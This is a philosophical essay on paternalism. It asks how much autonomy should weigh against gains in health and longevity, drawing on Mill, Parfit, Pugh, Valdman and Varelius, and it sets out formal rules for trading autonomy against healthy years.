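# How Much Autonomy Should Count Against Paternalistic Gains in Health and Longevity

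## The question and the terms it needs

Paternalism is interference with a person, without her consent, for her own good. Examples include seat-belt laws and a doctor keeping a bad diagnosis from a patient. Philosophers have argued at least since John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) over when, if ever, anyone may treat a competent adult this way. Much of the argument concerns autonomy, which means directing one's own life by one's own judgement and values. If autonomy is one good among several that make a life go well, then a large gain in health or length of life might outweigh a small loss of autonomy. Some philosophers deny that any such gain could outweigh even a small loss.

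Suppose a woman will stay healthy until she is 80, and a treatment would keep her healthy until 90. She is of sound mind and understands what the treatment does, but she refuses it. Someone gives it to her anyway. She still runs the rest of her life, but her autonomy falls from 1.00 to 0.95 on a scale from 0 (no autonomy) to 1 (full autonomy). These figures are hypothetical.

Whether the treatment leaves her better off is a separate question from whether that benefit would justify imposing it on her. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin considers the view that a benefit to the person, with no harm to anybody else, always settles what others may do. He finds this very implausible because it erases the difference between good done at someone's request and good imposed on her. So even if the treatment would benefit her, imposing it may still be wrong. If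 it would not benefit her, someone who overrides her purely for her own sake has no justification for doing so.

Deciding whether she gains also takes more than medical evidence. Dworkin observes that if a person's good consisted only of things like longer life, better health and more income, evidence could show whether the interference had helped. But if her good also includes making her own decisions, somebody has to judge what the lost decision was worth to her, and clinical data can't settle that. Some people may even hold that infringing a person's autonomy can never make her better off. Dworkin compares them to those who think nobody benefits from Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary tank in which a person floats while seeming to have wonderful experiences.

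### Three theories of a person's good

What the woman has lost depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, sorted the answers into three kinds, which most later writers have kept. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the life that best fulfils her desires. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for her whether or not she wants them.

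For a hedonist, the treatment harms the woman only to the extent that it makes her unhappy. If she resents it for a month and then forgets about it, the hedonist weighs that month of resentment against whatever happiness she gets from ten more years of good health.

On a desire theory, autonomy counts toward a person's well-being to the extent that she wants it. On Parfit's more plausible version, the Success Theory, only desires about one's own life count, and their frustration is bad for a person even if she never finds out. Someone who strongly wants not to be deceived is worse off for a deception she never discovers. A woman who strongly wants to make her own medical decisions would likewise be worse off if someone slipped a treatment into her food.

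A defender of the treatment might reply that at 85 she will be glad of it. Her gladness is some evidence, but it has to be considered alongside the attitude she would have taken to the shorter life she chose for herself. Parfit illustrates why by imagining a choice between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, neither of which he would regret. If the absence of regret proved a choice better, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. He concludes that a desire theory must look at the preferences a person would have had in each alternative, and at how strong they would have been.

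On the objective list theory, people do not want to be deceived because deception is bad for them, whereas on the Success Theory it is bad for them because they do not want it. Parfit's examples of goods include knowledge, rational activity, the development of one's abilities and being a good parent. His examples of bad things include deception, manipulation and the loss of liberty or dignity. He does not mention health or long life, but he offers his examples only as things such a list might contain, and he gives them no weights.

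This theory can support paternalism or count against it. Parfit borrows John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, although he could do important work in applied mathematics. The Success Theory may imply that counting grass is best for him. A list theorist can say that the man is wrong about his own good, which gives a paternalist a reason to intervene. But if self-direction is also on the list, forcing him to stop takes something good from him too, and the gain from doing mathematics has to outweigh that loss. The trade-off between autonomy and longevity is clearest under this theory, because both goods are on one list and neither depends on what the person wants.

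Parfit ended with a composite view instead of choosing among the three. On this view, the items on the list have little or no value for someone who neither enjoys nor wants them. That is awkward for a paternalist, because it suggests that ten healthy years might be worth much less to a woman who does not want what those years would contain.

*Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics* (Pugh 2020) gives the usual definitions of two kinds of value. Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and merely instrumental value if, like money, it is valuable only for the sake of something else. Of the three theories, only hedonism has to treat autonomy as merely instrumentally valuable, while desire theories and list theories can both give it final value.

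This affects whether the woman's loss of autonomy should be counted separately. If autonomy matters only because people who run their own lives tend to end up healthier and happier, then a full account of her health and happiness up to 90 already includes everything her autonomy did for her, and subtracting more for the fall to 0.95 would count the same loss twice. If autonomy has final value, the loss still counts after every effect on her health and happiness has been included.

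### Autonomy in one decision and over a life

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as acting on considerations and desires that are in some sense one's own and do not simply come from outside. The entry distinguishes autonomy, which concerns the desires and values that move a person to act, from freedom, which concerns the ability to act without constraint.

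If that separation is strict, it is hard to see why the woman's autonomy fell at all, since her values are the same after the treatment as before and she merely failed to get her way. Pugh's account can explain the fall because it gives autonomy both a decisional side, making up one's own mind, and a practical side, being able to act on the decision. Overriding a patient's refusal damages the practical side even if her mind is untouched. The drop from 1.00 to 0.95 makes sense only on an account at least as broad as Pugh's.

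It also needs a kind of autonomy that comes in degrees. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy: Normative* explains that people have more or less personal autonomy depending on capacities such as self-control and on circumstances such as the range of options open to them. Immanuel Kant's moral autonomy, the capacity of a rational being to give itself the moral law, is all or nothing, so no medical treatment could reduce it to 0.95. Autonomy as a right of sovereignty over oneself, one of four meanings that the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished, doesn't come in degrees either, because violating someone's right doesn't leave them with a fraction of it. Using a scale from 0 to 1 therefore means choosing which kind of autonomy to measure, and a Kantian could fairly object to that choice before any weighing begins.

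Autonomy in this sense does not require good decisions, so a refusal that everyone else thinks foolish can still be autonomous. On the standard view in bioethics, which Pugh takes from Beauchamp and Childress, a person acts autonomously if she acts intentionally, with understanding, and free of controlling influences. Pugh thinks this view is too thin, chiefly because it does not explain which influences undermine autonomy and why, but he agrees that the test should concern how someone reached her decision and should not prescribe its content.

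Local autonomy is autonomy in a particular decision, while global autonomy is living over time by one's own plans and commitments. A person may have one without the other. Suppose a novelist falls ill with a book half finished. Her doctor describes two reasonable treatments, and she tells him to pick one because she wants to spend her remaining energy on the book. By letting him choose, she gives up local autonomy in that decision, but her life follows her own plan more closely than if she had spent three weeks reading clinical trials. Pugh allows that giving up a local decision can serve global autonomy in cases like this.

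Autonomous local decisions can also undermine global autonomy. Pugh describes someone who values both a healthy life and the life of a gourmand and who keeps changing her mind about which comes first. Each decision may be fully her own, but together they prevent her from achieving either. Global autonomy therefore cannot be simply the sum of local decisions.

So 0.05 could represent quite different losses for the woman with the treatment. She may have refused it out of a mild preference. Or she may have planned her whole life around its natural length, in which case the treatment overturns the commitment behind all her other plans. Unlike her, the novelist asked her doctor to decide, and no scale of autonomy captures that difference.

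### Paternalism, hard and soft

Whether the person affected was asked matters because consent is part of the definition of paternalism. Dworkin's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives three conditions for one party to act paternalistically towards another. The first party interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy, by acting or failing to act, does so without her consent, and does so only because it believes this will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

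The novelist's doctor fails the consent condition, so he is not a paternalist. The woman's treatment meets all three conditions, provided that whoever gives it has only her good in mind. When the Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld a motorcycle-helmet law, it cited the risk that the public would have to support injured riders, which is a concern about the cost to other people. Dworkin found this reasoning dubious in *Paternalism*, an earlier essay with the same title as his entry. A treatment that also stopped a contagious disease would raise the same complication, so the running case assumes that the woman's treatment has no such effect.

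The earlier essay tied paternalism to coercion and drew most of its examples from law: helmets, compulsory pension contributions, bans on swimming without a lifeguard. The later definition also covers lies and withheld information, so the doctor who conceals a diagnosis counts as paternalistic even though he forces nobody to do anything. Dworkin also prefers to define the word neutrally, so that calling an act paternalistic doesn't imply that it is wrong.

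Mill's example of a damaged bridge illustrates the difference between the two main positions on when paternalism is permissible. A man is about to walk onto a bridge that will not hold him, and he does not speak the language of the bystanders who could warn him. A soft paternalist thinks the bystanders may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger, but must let him go if he does know and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist thinks they may, at least sometimes, stop him even then. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, states the soft view as the general claim that interference is justifiable only when the person did not choose the action in a substantially voluntary way.

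Treating the woman against her will is hard paternalism, because she is competent and informed and chose freely. If she had refused because she falsely believed the treatment would blind her, a soft paternalist could step in to correct that belief but would then have to accept whatever she decided.

Errors about value are harder to classify. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe asks whether a person's judgement is mistaken by a standard within her evaluative outlook, which includes her "true" or "ideal" self, or only by a standard wholly outside it. Suppose the woman cares most about seeing her grandchildren grow up and has not noticed that refusing treatment makes this unlikely. Someone who overrode her refusal could then claim to be acting on her values. If she instead cared less about longevity than other people think she should, she would be mistaken only by an external standard.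 Imposing the treatment is harder to justify in this second case.

### Price or priority

There are two broad answers to the woman's case. The trade-off answer is that a large enough gain in another good can make up for a given loss of autonomy. If three healthy years, to invent one more figure, would just make up for a fall from 1.00 to 0.95, a treatment that brought ten would leave her well ahead. The priority answer is that no number of healthy years would make up for the loss.

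Dworkin argues that both answers can be found in Mill. Mill presumed that government should leave people alone in economic matters unless some great good required otherwise, but he allowed no such exception for paternalism towards competent adults. Dworkin asks why the two should differ, and finds two arguments against paternalism in Mill. The first, a practical one, is that individuals know their own circumstances best and care most about how their lives go, so outsiders who overrule them will usually do more harm than good. Evidence can defeat this argument, and Dworkin thinks it does in some cases, such as seat belts. The second, which does not depend on results, is that being able to choose is a good even when the choice is foolish, and that coercing a person for her own good denies her standing as an independent agent. Mill wrote that a man's way of laying out his existence is best "because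 it is his own mode."

The second argument does not by itself show that autonomy takes priority. Something can be good apart from its results and still be outweighed by larger goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that a consequentialist, who judges acts by how much good they produce, can include autonomy among the goods to maximise. An argument for priority needs either a further premise about how much autonomy counts or a different starting point. Kantians, whose objections to paternalism are often absolute, hold that overriding an adult's decision treats her as a mere means to her own good. Arneson describes a related appeal to a right of autonomy that paternalism violates whatever its consequences. Someone who makes that appeal can accept that the woman is better off at 90 and still say that nobody should have treated her.

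A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than humans across nearly all fields, would sharpen the disagreement, because it could offer gains large enough to outweigh almost any finite value placed on autonomy. It might also know a person's good better than she does. That would greatly weaken Mill's practical argument, and the case against paternalism would then depend mainly on the other argument.

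## Deciding whether autonomy is good for its own sake

The woman's fall from 1.00 to 0.95 counts as a separate loss only if autonomy is good for its own sake. *Why we have duties of autonomy towards marginal agents* distinguishes autonomy as a means to well-being from autonomy as a part of it, as keeping time is part of playing the piano well.

Someone who values autonomy only as a means can still oppose paternalism. *The Euthyphro Dilemma, Assisted Dying, and a Virtue Ethics Approach to Autonomy* denies that autonomy is a good in itself but opposes overriding competent patients, partly on the grounds that forced treatment does psychological damage severe enough to outweigh even saving the patient's life. This empirical claim can hardly be true of every patient. A woman who swallowed the treatment in her soup and never found out would suffer no such damage. Whether it was wrong to treat her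 depends almost entirely on whether autonomy is good for its own sake.

### The personal despot

Hedonists can easily explain why autonomy is useful by using Mill's practical argument that people who choose for themselves usually end up happier. Many readers have thought that Mill valued autonomy only for this reason, but Pugh suspects that Mill counted it as part of the utility he wanted to promote.

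People also make mistakes about what will make them happy. Pugh imagines a young man who rejects his parents' advice, goes into finance, dislikes it, and later regrets the family life he gave up. Thomas Hurka makes a similar point in *Why Value Autonomy?*. A hedonist can accept all of this. Autonomy, like any means to happiness, sometimes fails, as it did for this man, but most people may still do better by choosing for themselves.

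To refute the hedonist, Pugh needs an example of a life that is happier without autonomy but worse for the person living it. He finds one in a remark by the philosopher James Griffin. Griffin imagines being convinced that a "personal despot" would give him more desirable experiences than he gives himself, and says he would still "want to go on being my own master." Pugh calls the reasoning behind this the Personal Despot Argument. According to hedonism, the happier of two lives is always better for the person living it, and Griffin would be happier under the despot. If that life would be worse for him, then hedonism is false and something besides happiness has final value. Autonomy is the obvious candidate, because the despot takes it away.

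A hedonist can reply that Griffin reports only what he would want, and people often want things that are bad for them. The hedonist can add that Griffin may be unable to fully believe that a despot with complete power over him would be reliably kind, in which case his reluctance is ordinary caution.

A hypothetical comparison of two lives that are already over removes the need for caution. Both people were equally happy and had the same health, friends and career. One made the decisions that led there, while a despot secretly made them for the other. Nothing can go wrong any more, so distrust of the despot is irrelevant. If the self-directed life still seems to have gone better, a hedonist has to explain that judgement away, perhaps as a useful habit of valuing independence that persists even where independence brings no benefit. That could be right. But the same reasoning would explain away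 the value of everything else thought to matter apart from happiness, including knowledge and friendship, so it will mostly persuade people who are already hedonists.

Desire theories and list theories can both accept the judgement, though on a desire theory the despot harms only people who want to run their own lives. The philosopher L. W. Sumner identifies well-being with the happiness of an informed and autonomous subject. Taken strictly, this implies that the happiness a despot produces adds nothing to well-being. Pugh thinks this goes too far, because pleasure under a despot still does a person some good, even though her life is badly impoverished. He concludes that autonomy cannot be the only good or the source of all the others.

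This argument doesn't show how much autonomy is worth. Griffin doesn't specify how much happier the despot would make him, and the despot takes charge of his whole life. So his refusal implies at most that losing nearly all his autonomy would be worse for him than forgoing some unstated gain in happiness. We can't infer from this how bad a fall of 0.05 would be. Pugh assigns autonomy no definite value and allows that it may matter more in one person's conception of a good life than in another's.

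He does hold that imposing other good things on someone can't replicate what autonomy contributes to her life. That leaves open whether enough health could compensate for losing it. Nothing replicates a particular friendship either, yet people move abroad for work knowing that a friendship will fade. They may be right to go, even though the new job doesn't replace what they lose.

### A committee of experts

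In *Outsourcing Self-Government*, Mikhail Valdman objects that the Personal Despot Argument conflates two things people value: making decisions for themselves and having their decisions reflect their deepest goals and values. A despot threatens both, since he might make Griffin happier by changing what Griffin cares about.

Valdman separates them by replacing the despot with a committee. Someone can give a group of experts the final say over how she acts. The experts take her goals and values as given, and are better than she is at working out how to reach those goals and live by those values. Pugh illustrates their role with a man called David, who must choose between two ways of pursuing a goal, only one of which will work. The committee steps in only if David is about to choose the one that won't.

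Valdman thinks people should prefer the committee to governing themselves because their lives would go better by their own standards. People already let somebody else organise their finances, and few of them feel that they have stopped living their own lives. On his account, people need an "acceptable" life, one that accords with their own freely chosen goals and values, and the committee is better at securing that than they are. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) puts an AI in much the same position, offering people better lives in exchange for their freedom.

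If Valdman is right, people recoil from the despot because he might tamper with their values, and making their own decisions has no value in itself. If the woman's refusal is a mistake by her own values, as in Ben-Moshe's account of internal error, a committee serving her goals would choose the treatment, and Valdman could say that she loses nothing important by having it. But if she is mistaken only by other people's standards, whoever imposes the treatment is putting longevity ahead of her own values, as a despot might, and the argument for the committee does not support that.

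She also never handed over any authority. Valdman describes an offer that a person can accept or decline. Even if everyone ought to accept it, it wouldn't follow that experts may take over the decisions of someone who declines.

### What the committee cannot do for someone

Pugh answers that people have some goals nobody else can achieve for them. His example is Rachmaninov's second concerto. One person may want to play it only in the crude sense of hitting the right keys in the right order. If she could download that ability, she would have what she wanted. Another wants to play it according to her own interpretation, deciding which phrases need emphasis and how hard to strike the keys. If experts decide those things for her, she hasn't achieved her goal, however good the performance sounds.

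Pugh borrows two terms from Rob Goodman to explain the difference. Outcome goods are the benefits an activity produces, and process goods lie in doing the activity well. Financial security is an outcome good, so a person can leave her investments to an adviser and still get what she wanted from them. Interpreting the concerto, by contrast, is a process good.

The pianist example shows that there are limits to what anyone can sensibly delegate, but it is weak evidence that autonomy is valuable for its own sake. A committee that knew the pianist's values would know that she wanted her own interpretation, and it would not interfere with her playing. Pugh is willing to suppose this for the sake of argument. A sceptic could add that the value lies in her creativity, which can be listed as a separate good.

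The concerto example also has little bearing on the woman's case. Pugh regards recovery from illness as typically an outcome good, and ten extra years of health seem much the same, since her joints and heart will work equally well whoever chose the treatment. Her case would be different if she had wanted to meet old age in a particular way and part of what she valued was handling it herself.

Pugh's other answer applies even where outcome goods are at stake. The committee overrides local decisions to keep a person's life in line with her own long-term commitments, which is what he means by global autonomy. Someone who accepts the committee therefore gives up one part of her autonomy for the sake of another. Pugh thinks this can be a reasonable exchange, because deep commitments help to make people who they are, whereas a decision about lunch usually doesn't. A person who makes this exchange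 may still value autonomy for its own sake.

That is enough to block Valdman's inference, but it does not settle whether global autonomy is valuable only as a means. A person might want her commitments honoured only because she will be more contented if they are. Ruling that out requires comparing two equally happy lives, so Pugh's claim about final value still depends on the Personal Despot Argument.

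Some of this disagreement is about what the word "autonomy" means. Valdman can accept that living by one's own values matters for its own sake, but deny that someone who lives this way is self-governing when a committee makes the decisions. If autonomy means directing one's life by one's own judgement and values, the committee preserves only part of it, because it follows the person's values but uses its own judgement.

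Pugh's own account suggests that the lost part matters. He argues that the decisional and practical sides of autonomy have final value only together. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who was enslaved, chose a life of philosophy despite having almost no freedom. Pugh argues that this does not show the decisional side is enough, since Epictetus could still philosophise and so had the freedom he needed for that goal.

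If a committee corrected someone's decisions every day for forty years, her life would closely match her plans, but she would seldom have acted on her own decisions. By Pugh's standard, most of what makes autonomy valuable would be missing. Giving up local autonomy for global autonomy therefore looks attractive only when interventions are occasional, as a single imposed treatment is. If the treatment really did serve the woman's deepest plans, then on Pugh's account, she has a much weaker complaint about her well-being than someone whose decisions were corrected daily.

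She might still have a different complaint. Pugh discusses David Archard's case of someone who puts a painless swab in another person's mouth without consent. The swab doesn't stop that person from living as they choose, but it violates their right to bodily integrity. A treatment could likewise wrong her even if it advanced all her plans.

### Varelius's case for instrumental value

In *The value of autonomy in medical ethics*, Varelius (2006) concludes that patients' autonomy has only instrumental value in medicine. He argues against the claim that people would refuse to delegate important choices even to someone they believed would choose better, and that this refusal shows how much they value autonomy for its own sake.

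The section *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* describes a woman, A, who has failed to find a suitable partner or a satisfying job. Experts offer to choose both for her, and she knows of studies in which people were more satisfied with marriages and jobs that experts had picked. Varelius thinks she would welcome the offer, and that she could be reluctant only if she weren't really interested in finding a good partner and career. He then imagines that she declines. She marries and divorces twice, comes to find her work tedious, grows depressed and turns to drink. When a friend asks whether she can find anything of value in her life, she answers that at least she brought about the disaster herself. Varelius says we would take this as a bitter joke, but it could be a serious answer if autonomy had value apart from well-being.

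The joke is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who thinks autonomy is one good among several can agree that A's life went terribly and that having chosen it is little comfort. A small good is still good when large evils surround it, though a person in despair may well not care about it. Varelius anticipates this reply and answers that the people he is criticising claim much more. They claim that we value making our own choices so highly that we won't give it up even for better results. If that were true, A should care at least as much about her autonomy as about her well-being. This is a fair answer to anyone who gives autonomy priority, but it doesn't count against the modest claim that autonomy has some final value. That claim is enough for the fall from 1.00 to 0.95 to count as a loss.

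Varelius's example of B, whose life is already going well, comes closer to testing the modest claim. B likes her fiancé and her career, and the experts could offer only a small improvement. Varelius thinks she might accept their offer. If she refused, her attachment to her fiancé or her doubt that experts know her better than she knows herself would be enough to explain it. He adds that when he is reluctant to let others choose for him, he finds he is thinking about whether they would choose well, not about agency or self-expression.

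These explanations are plausible for real choices, and they make people's refusals weaker evidence of what has final value. B's refusal is therefore poor evidence for or against the final value of autonomy. The two finished lives are better evidence, because neither person has a fiancé to lose or any doubt about the experts. Even then, the self-directed life seems to many people to have gone better.

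Varelius also argues that delegating needn't reduce autonomy. A patient who agrees to an operation remains autonomous with respect to it, even though she doesn't choose each of the surgeon's movements. Similarly, a person who freely lets experts choose her job is still governing herself, particularly if she can withdraw her consent. She may even become more autonomous, since her life will go more as she wants. If so, an unwillingness to delegate isn't evidence about the value of autonomy, because delegating wouldn't reduce it.

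This is a good objection to any version of the despot story in which the subject agrees to hand over power and can later change her mind. It fails if the despot takes power without asking, or if she can't take it back. In the comparison of finished lives, the despot acted in secret, so the person he controlled never delegated anything. The woman in the running case didn't either, since she said no.

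### Why running one's own life might be good

Even people who share the intuition about the despot may want to know why making one's own decisions is good. According to the philosopher Colburn, Joseph Raz describes autonomy as an ideal of self-creation, in which a person is part author of her own life. Pugh similarly argues that other people can give someone pleasure, knowledge or health, but we can say she has realised these goods in her life herself only if she pursues them through her own commitments. He adds that autonomy may increase what the other goods are worth to her, which would make it harder to value autonomy separately.

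Varelius doubts explanations of this sort. Defenders of autonomy say that when we choose for ourselves, we exercise our rational capacities, express ourselves and give our lives a distinctive character. Varelius replies that an enslaved person can exercise rational capacities without having any real options, and that it isn't clear that anyone should want a distinctive life. He also points out that most of these defenders hold a procedural view, on which autonomy depends on how someone reaches a decision, not on what she decides. They would contradict that view if they said that an autonomous person must want to stand out, because this implies that someone who prefers a quiet and ordinary life isn't autonomous.

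The point about distinctiveness is hard to answer, and defenders would do better to drop distinctiveness, since authorship doesn't require it. Somebody who decides to stay in her home town, take over her mother's shop and live much as her neighbours do has directed her life as fully as an explorer has. Defenders also don't have to claim that autonomous people are thinking about authorship when they refuse to delegate. On an objective list theory, something can be good for a person even if she never thinks about it, so Varelius's report of his own thoughts doesn't count against the value of authorship.

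Agency offers another explanation of why autonomy might be good for its own sake. *The Euthyphro Dilemma, Assisted Dying, and a Virtue Ethics Approach to Autonomy* borrows a definition of human agency as making a causal impact on the world and determining facts about it. It argues that only a person's own choices can make her agency effective, and that force, deception and coercion cannot. From this it draws the opposite conclusion, that respecting her decisions is valuable as a means. But if having an effect on the world through one's choices is good in itself, then so is shaping one's own life, which is one way of having that effect. The woman determines how long she will stay healthy if people respect her refusal of the treatment, but somebody else determines it if they override her, even if she never finds out.

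Understood this way, autonomy would seem to be worth having even when a person uses it badly, and Varelius finds that hard to accept. He thinks bad choices are worse for us the more they are our own doing. He asks why someone who autonomously commits what she herself regards as a terrible crime should be glad that she did it herself.

Pugh considers a man called Paul, who enjoys hurting people and has built his sense of purpose around it. Pugh says that Paul's acting autonomously may make the situation worse and Paul more to blame, but he sees no compelling reason to think it makes things worse for Paul. Claiming that it does would require assuming that acting immorally is itself bad for the person who does it, a controversial claim that needs its own defence.

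Paul endorses what he does, while Varelius's criminal condemns her own act. This difference matters for paternalism because one could hold that self-direction benefits people only when they endorse what they have chosen. Pugh leaves room for a hybrid theory of this kind, similar to Parfit's composite view. On such a theory, a patient who refused treatment in a panic and was horrified by her refusal the next morning might lose little when her doctors overrode it. The woman in the running case thought her refusal through and stands by it, so on this theory she would lose something valuable if her doctors overrode it, even though they may think the choice foolish.

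## Choosing a rule for combining autonomy with health and longevity

Someone who accepts that autonomy is good for its own sake still has to decide how it combines with other goods. In *Value Incommensurability*, Andersson and Herlitz explain that Griffin distinguished five things people might mean by calling two values incommensurable, or lacking a common measure. The existence of several irreducible values is only one of the five. So two people can accept the same list of goods and still disagree about the woman's treatment.

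Let H be the number of healthy years in her whole life, A her level of autonomy and W her well-being. The treatment raises H from 80 to 90 and lowers A from 1.00 to 0.95. The table uses five rules to calculate W from these figures. Every constant in the formulas is hypothetical, and values of W are comparable only within a row.

| Rule | Formula | W without treatment | W with treatment | Healthy life that makes up for a loss of 0.05 |
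|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | W = H + 100A | 180 | 185 | 85 years |
| Product | W = H × A | 80 | 85.5 | about 84 years |
| Floor | W = H + 100A, with A at least 0.80 | 180 | 185 | 85 years |
| Discontinuity | W = 100A + 40H/(H + 80) | 120 | about 116 | about 133 years |
| Lexical priority | compare A first, and H only if A is equal | no single number | no single number | no length is enough |

### Adding autonomy to healthy years

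The general form of the sum is W = H + wA, where the weight w is the number of healthy years that would make up for losing all of one's autonomy. The treatment gives the woman ten years but takes away autonomy worth 0.05w, so she gains overall whenever w is below 200. At w = 100, the autonomy she loses is worth five healthy years, which leaves her with a net gain of five.

This rule is attractive because it makes disagreements easy to locate. A doctor who favours the treatment and a friend who opposes it can each state the value of w they would use, and then argue about that value. The rule assumes that the two goods can be ranked against each other, but Andersson and Herlitz point out that any trade-off assumes this, because it treats a gain in one good as compensation for a loss in another.

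A constant w becomes hard to accept when the losses of autonomy are large. Under the rule with w = 100, a despot who took over the woman's whole life and gave her 101 extra healthy years would leave her better off. Raising w to 1,000 only raises the number of years needed to 1,001. The rule also requires the same number of healthy years to make up for a fall in autonomy from 0.05 to 0 as for a fall from 1.00 to 0.95, although the first takes away all the control a person has left and the second leaves her with nearly all of it.

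### Multiplying, and Pugh's idea of amplification

If W = H × A, autonomy determines how much each healthy year is worth. The woman's well-being rises from 80 to 85.5. She would break even at about 84.2 healthy years, so a treatment that added only four years would leave her slightly worse off.

Under the product rule, healthy years must rise by about 5.3% to make up for a 5% fall in autonomy. That is about two more years for someone with a healthy life of 40 years, and about 42 more for someone with a healthy life of 800. Under the sum rule with w = 100, each would need five more years.

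The best reason for treating autonomy as something like a multiplier is Pugh's idea that it amplifies the value of the goods a person pursues for herself. He offers no formula, and a plain product doesn't quite fit his view, because it makes a long and healthy life worth nothing when A is 0, whereas he allows that pleasure under a despot has some value. A closer fit is W = H(1 + kA), where a healthy year has some value without any autonomy and k is how much full autonomy adds to it. With k = 1, the woman's well-being rises from 160 to 175.5, and about two extra healthy years are enough to make up for her lost autonomy. A larger k raises that number, but never above the 4.2 years that the plain product gives. So anyone who thinks that autonomy matters only as an amplifier of this kind should conclude that the treatment benefits her, whatever value they choose for k.

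A critic could object that this formula amplifies all 90 years, although she did not choose the last ten. If those ten years count only at their bare value of 1 each, W is 80 × 1.95 + 10 = 166, which is still more than 160. This assumption is probably too harsh, since she will decide for herself what to do with those years.

Autonomy's value can't lie only in amplifying H if H measures only healthy years. Someone ill since birth would have an H of 0, so her autonomy would be worth nothing to her, which is absurd. Either H has to represent all the goods in a life other than autonomy, or autonomy needs its own term.

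### A floor under autonomy

Under a floor rule, people may trade autonomy for health as long as A stays at or above some minimum, here 0.80. The treatment leaves the woman at 0.95, so only the ordinary sum matters, and at w = 100 she gains. If she had started at 0.84, the same treatment would have lowered her to 0.79, which no number of extra years could make acceptable. A series of small treatments could also lower her from 1.00 to the floor.

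This rule suits someone who thinks that small losses of control are a normal part of life but that nobody should give up control of her life entirely. An argument by the philosopher Erik Carlson, which Knutsson (2016) reports, lends it some support. On Carlson's objective list theory, a life goes very well only if it contains at least some degree of all or most of the main kinds of good, such as pleasure, knowledge, friendship and freedom. Adding more and more pleasure to a life that contains little else can keep improving it slightly without ever making it very good. If autonomy is one of these goods, no amount of health might be enough to make a life without it very good. But Carlson's argument requires only some degree of each good, so it supports a floor somewhere above 0 and gives no reason to put it as high as 0.80.

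A floor also makes more sense as a limit on what anyone may take from a person than as a measure of how well her life goes. If every life at or above 0.80 were better than every life below it, ten healthy years at 0.80 would be better than ninety at 0.79, which hardly anyone would believe. A defender can avoid this result by saying that the floor limits what doctors and officials may do, and that well-being changes smoothly across it.

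### Discontinuity

Griffin uses the word "discontinuity" for cases in which "enough of A outranks any amount of B," although smaller amounts of A may be tradable. The formula W = 100A + 40H/(H + 80) has this property, with health as B. Each healthy year adds less than the one before. The first 80 years add 20 units of well-being, the next ten add only about 1.2, and the total from health always stays below 40. An autonomy of 0.40 contributes 40 units, so it outranks any number of healthy years.

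The treatment takes five units from the woman and gives her about 1.2, so her well-being falls from 120 to about 116. To make up for the loss, she would need a healthy life of about 133 years, 53 more than she would have without the treatment. She would need 240 years for an autonomy loss of 0.10, 560 for 0.15, and 3,120 for 0.19. No lifespan would make up for a loss of 0.20 or more, because her 80 healthy years already contribute 20 units and further years, however many, would add less than 20.

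That limit depends on how many healthy years she could otherwise expect. If she could expect only 20, health would contribute 8 units to her life, and more healthy years could add almost 32. A long enough life could then make up for any loss of autonomy below 0.32. People in poor health would therefore have more reason to trade autonomy for treatment than people who are already well, which seems right.

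Knutsson credits Carlson and the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz with suggesting that one good can be superior to another because the value of the lesser good approaches a limit. Their suggestion has the advantage of working with ordinary numbers and addition, without treating autonomy as infinitely valuable.

Griffin's definition of discontinuity also covers cases in which, once someone has enough of B, any amount of A outranks any further amount of B. If 75 healthy years counted as enough, a treatment that extended someone's healthy life from 80 to 90 years would not be worth even a slight loss of autonomy, but one that extended it from 50 to 60 might be.

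The intuitive case for discontinuity comes from comparing very good lives with longer but drab ones. Griffin finds it plausible that fifty years at a very high level of well-being, with close relationships, real accomplishment and great art, outrank any number of years barely worth living. The economist Mozaffar Qizilbash, in a chapter of the book that Andersson and Herlitz edited, discusses this alongside an example from Parfit, who would choose a Century of Ecstasy over a Drab Eternity, an endless life whose only pleasures are muzak and potatoes.

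These examples are a poor guide to the woman's case. Life in the Drab Eternity lacks nearly everything that makes life worth living, but the woman's extra years would contain friends, work and 95% of her autonomy. The comparison fits better if somebody else would run her entire life for ten thousand years. But some philosophers, including Alastair Norcross and John Broome (both cited by Knutsson), think our views about very large numbers are unreliable, and an imagined ten thousand years may not feel much longer than an imagined five hundred. Parfit answered a similar worry about very large populations by saying that we can understand the claim that no number would be enough even if we can't picture the numbers.

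### The argument from small steps

Griffin noticed a difficulty with his own example. It might be worth giving up fifty years with the best Rembrandts and Vermeers for fifty-five years with only the rest of the Dutch School, and then giving up those fifty-five years for sixty with the school's nineteenth-century revival. If every such exchange is an improvement, someone ends up preferring an enormous number of years of kitsch to the fifty years she started with.

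The same thing can happen with autonomy. Lower the woman's level by 0.01 at a time, and each time add enough healthy years to leave her a little better off. If this always works, a hundred steps lead to a life with no autonomy at all that is better for her than the life she began with. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to hold that, somewhere along the way, no number of years makes up for losing another 0.01. (She could also deny that "better than" carries over from one step to the next, but that is a high price to pay.)

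Knutsson presents an argument of this form by Gustaf Arrhenius, who finds it implausible that one thing could be superior in this way to something only marginally different. Rabinowicz isn't troubled by it. Under the floor rule, the break comes between 0.80 and 0.79, and it's fair to ask what is special about that hundredth. Under the discontinuity formula, the break comes no later than the step from 0.81 to 0.80. By then the woman would have at least 3,120 healthy years, and no number of further years could add one more unit.

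The discontinuity formula at least explains why the trading stops: extra health has become almost worthless to her. But a healthy person of 900 might enjoy the coming year just as much as a healthy person of 30. If so, the value of healthy years doesn't level off, and the formula is wrong about health, even if it is right about autonomy.

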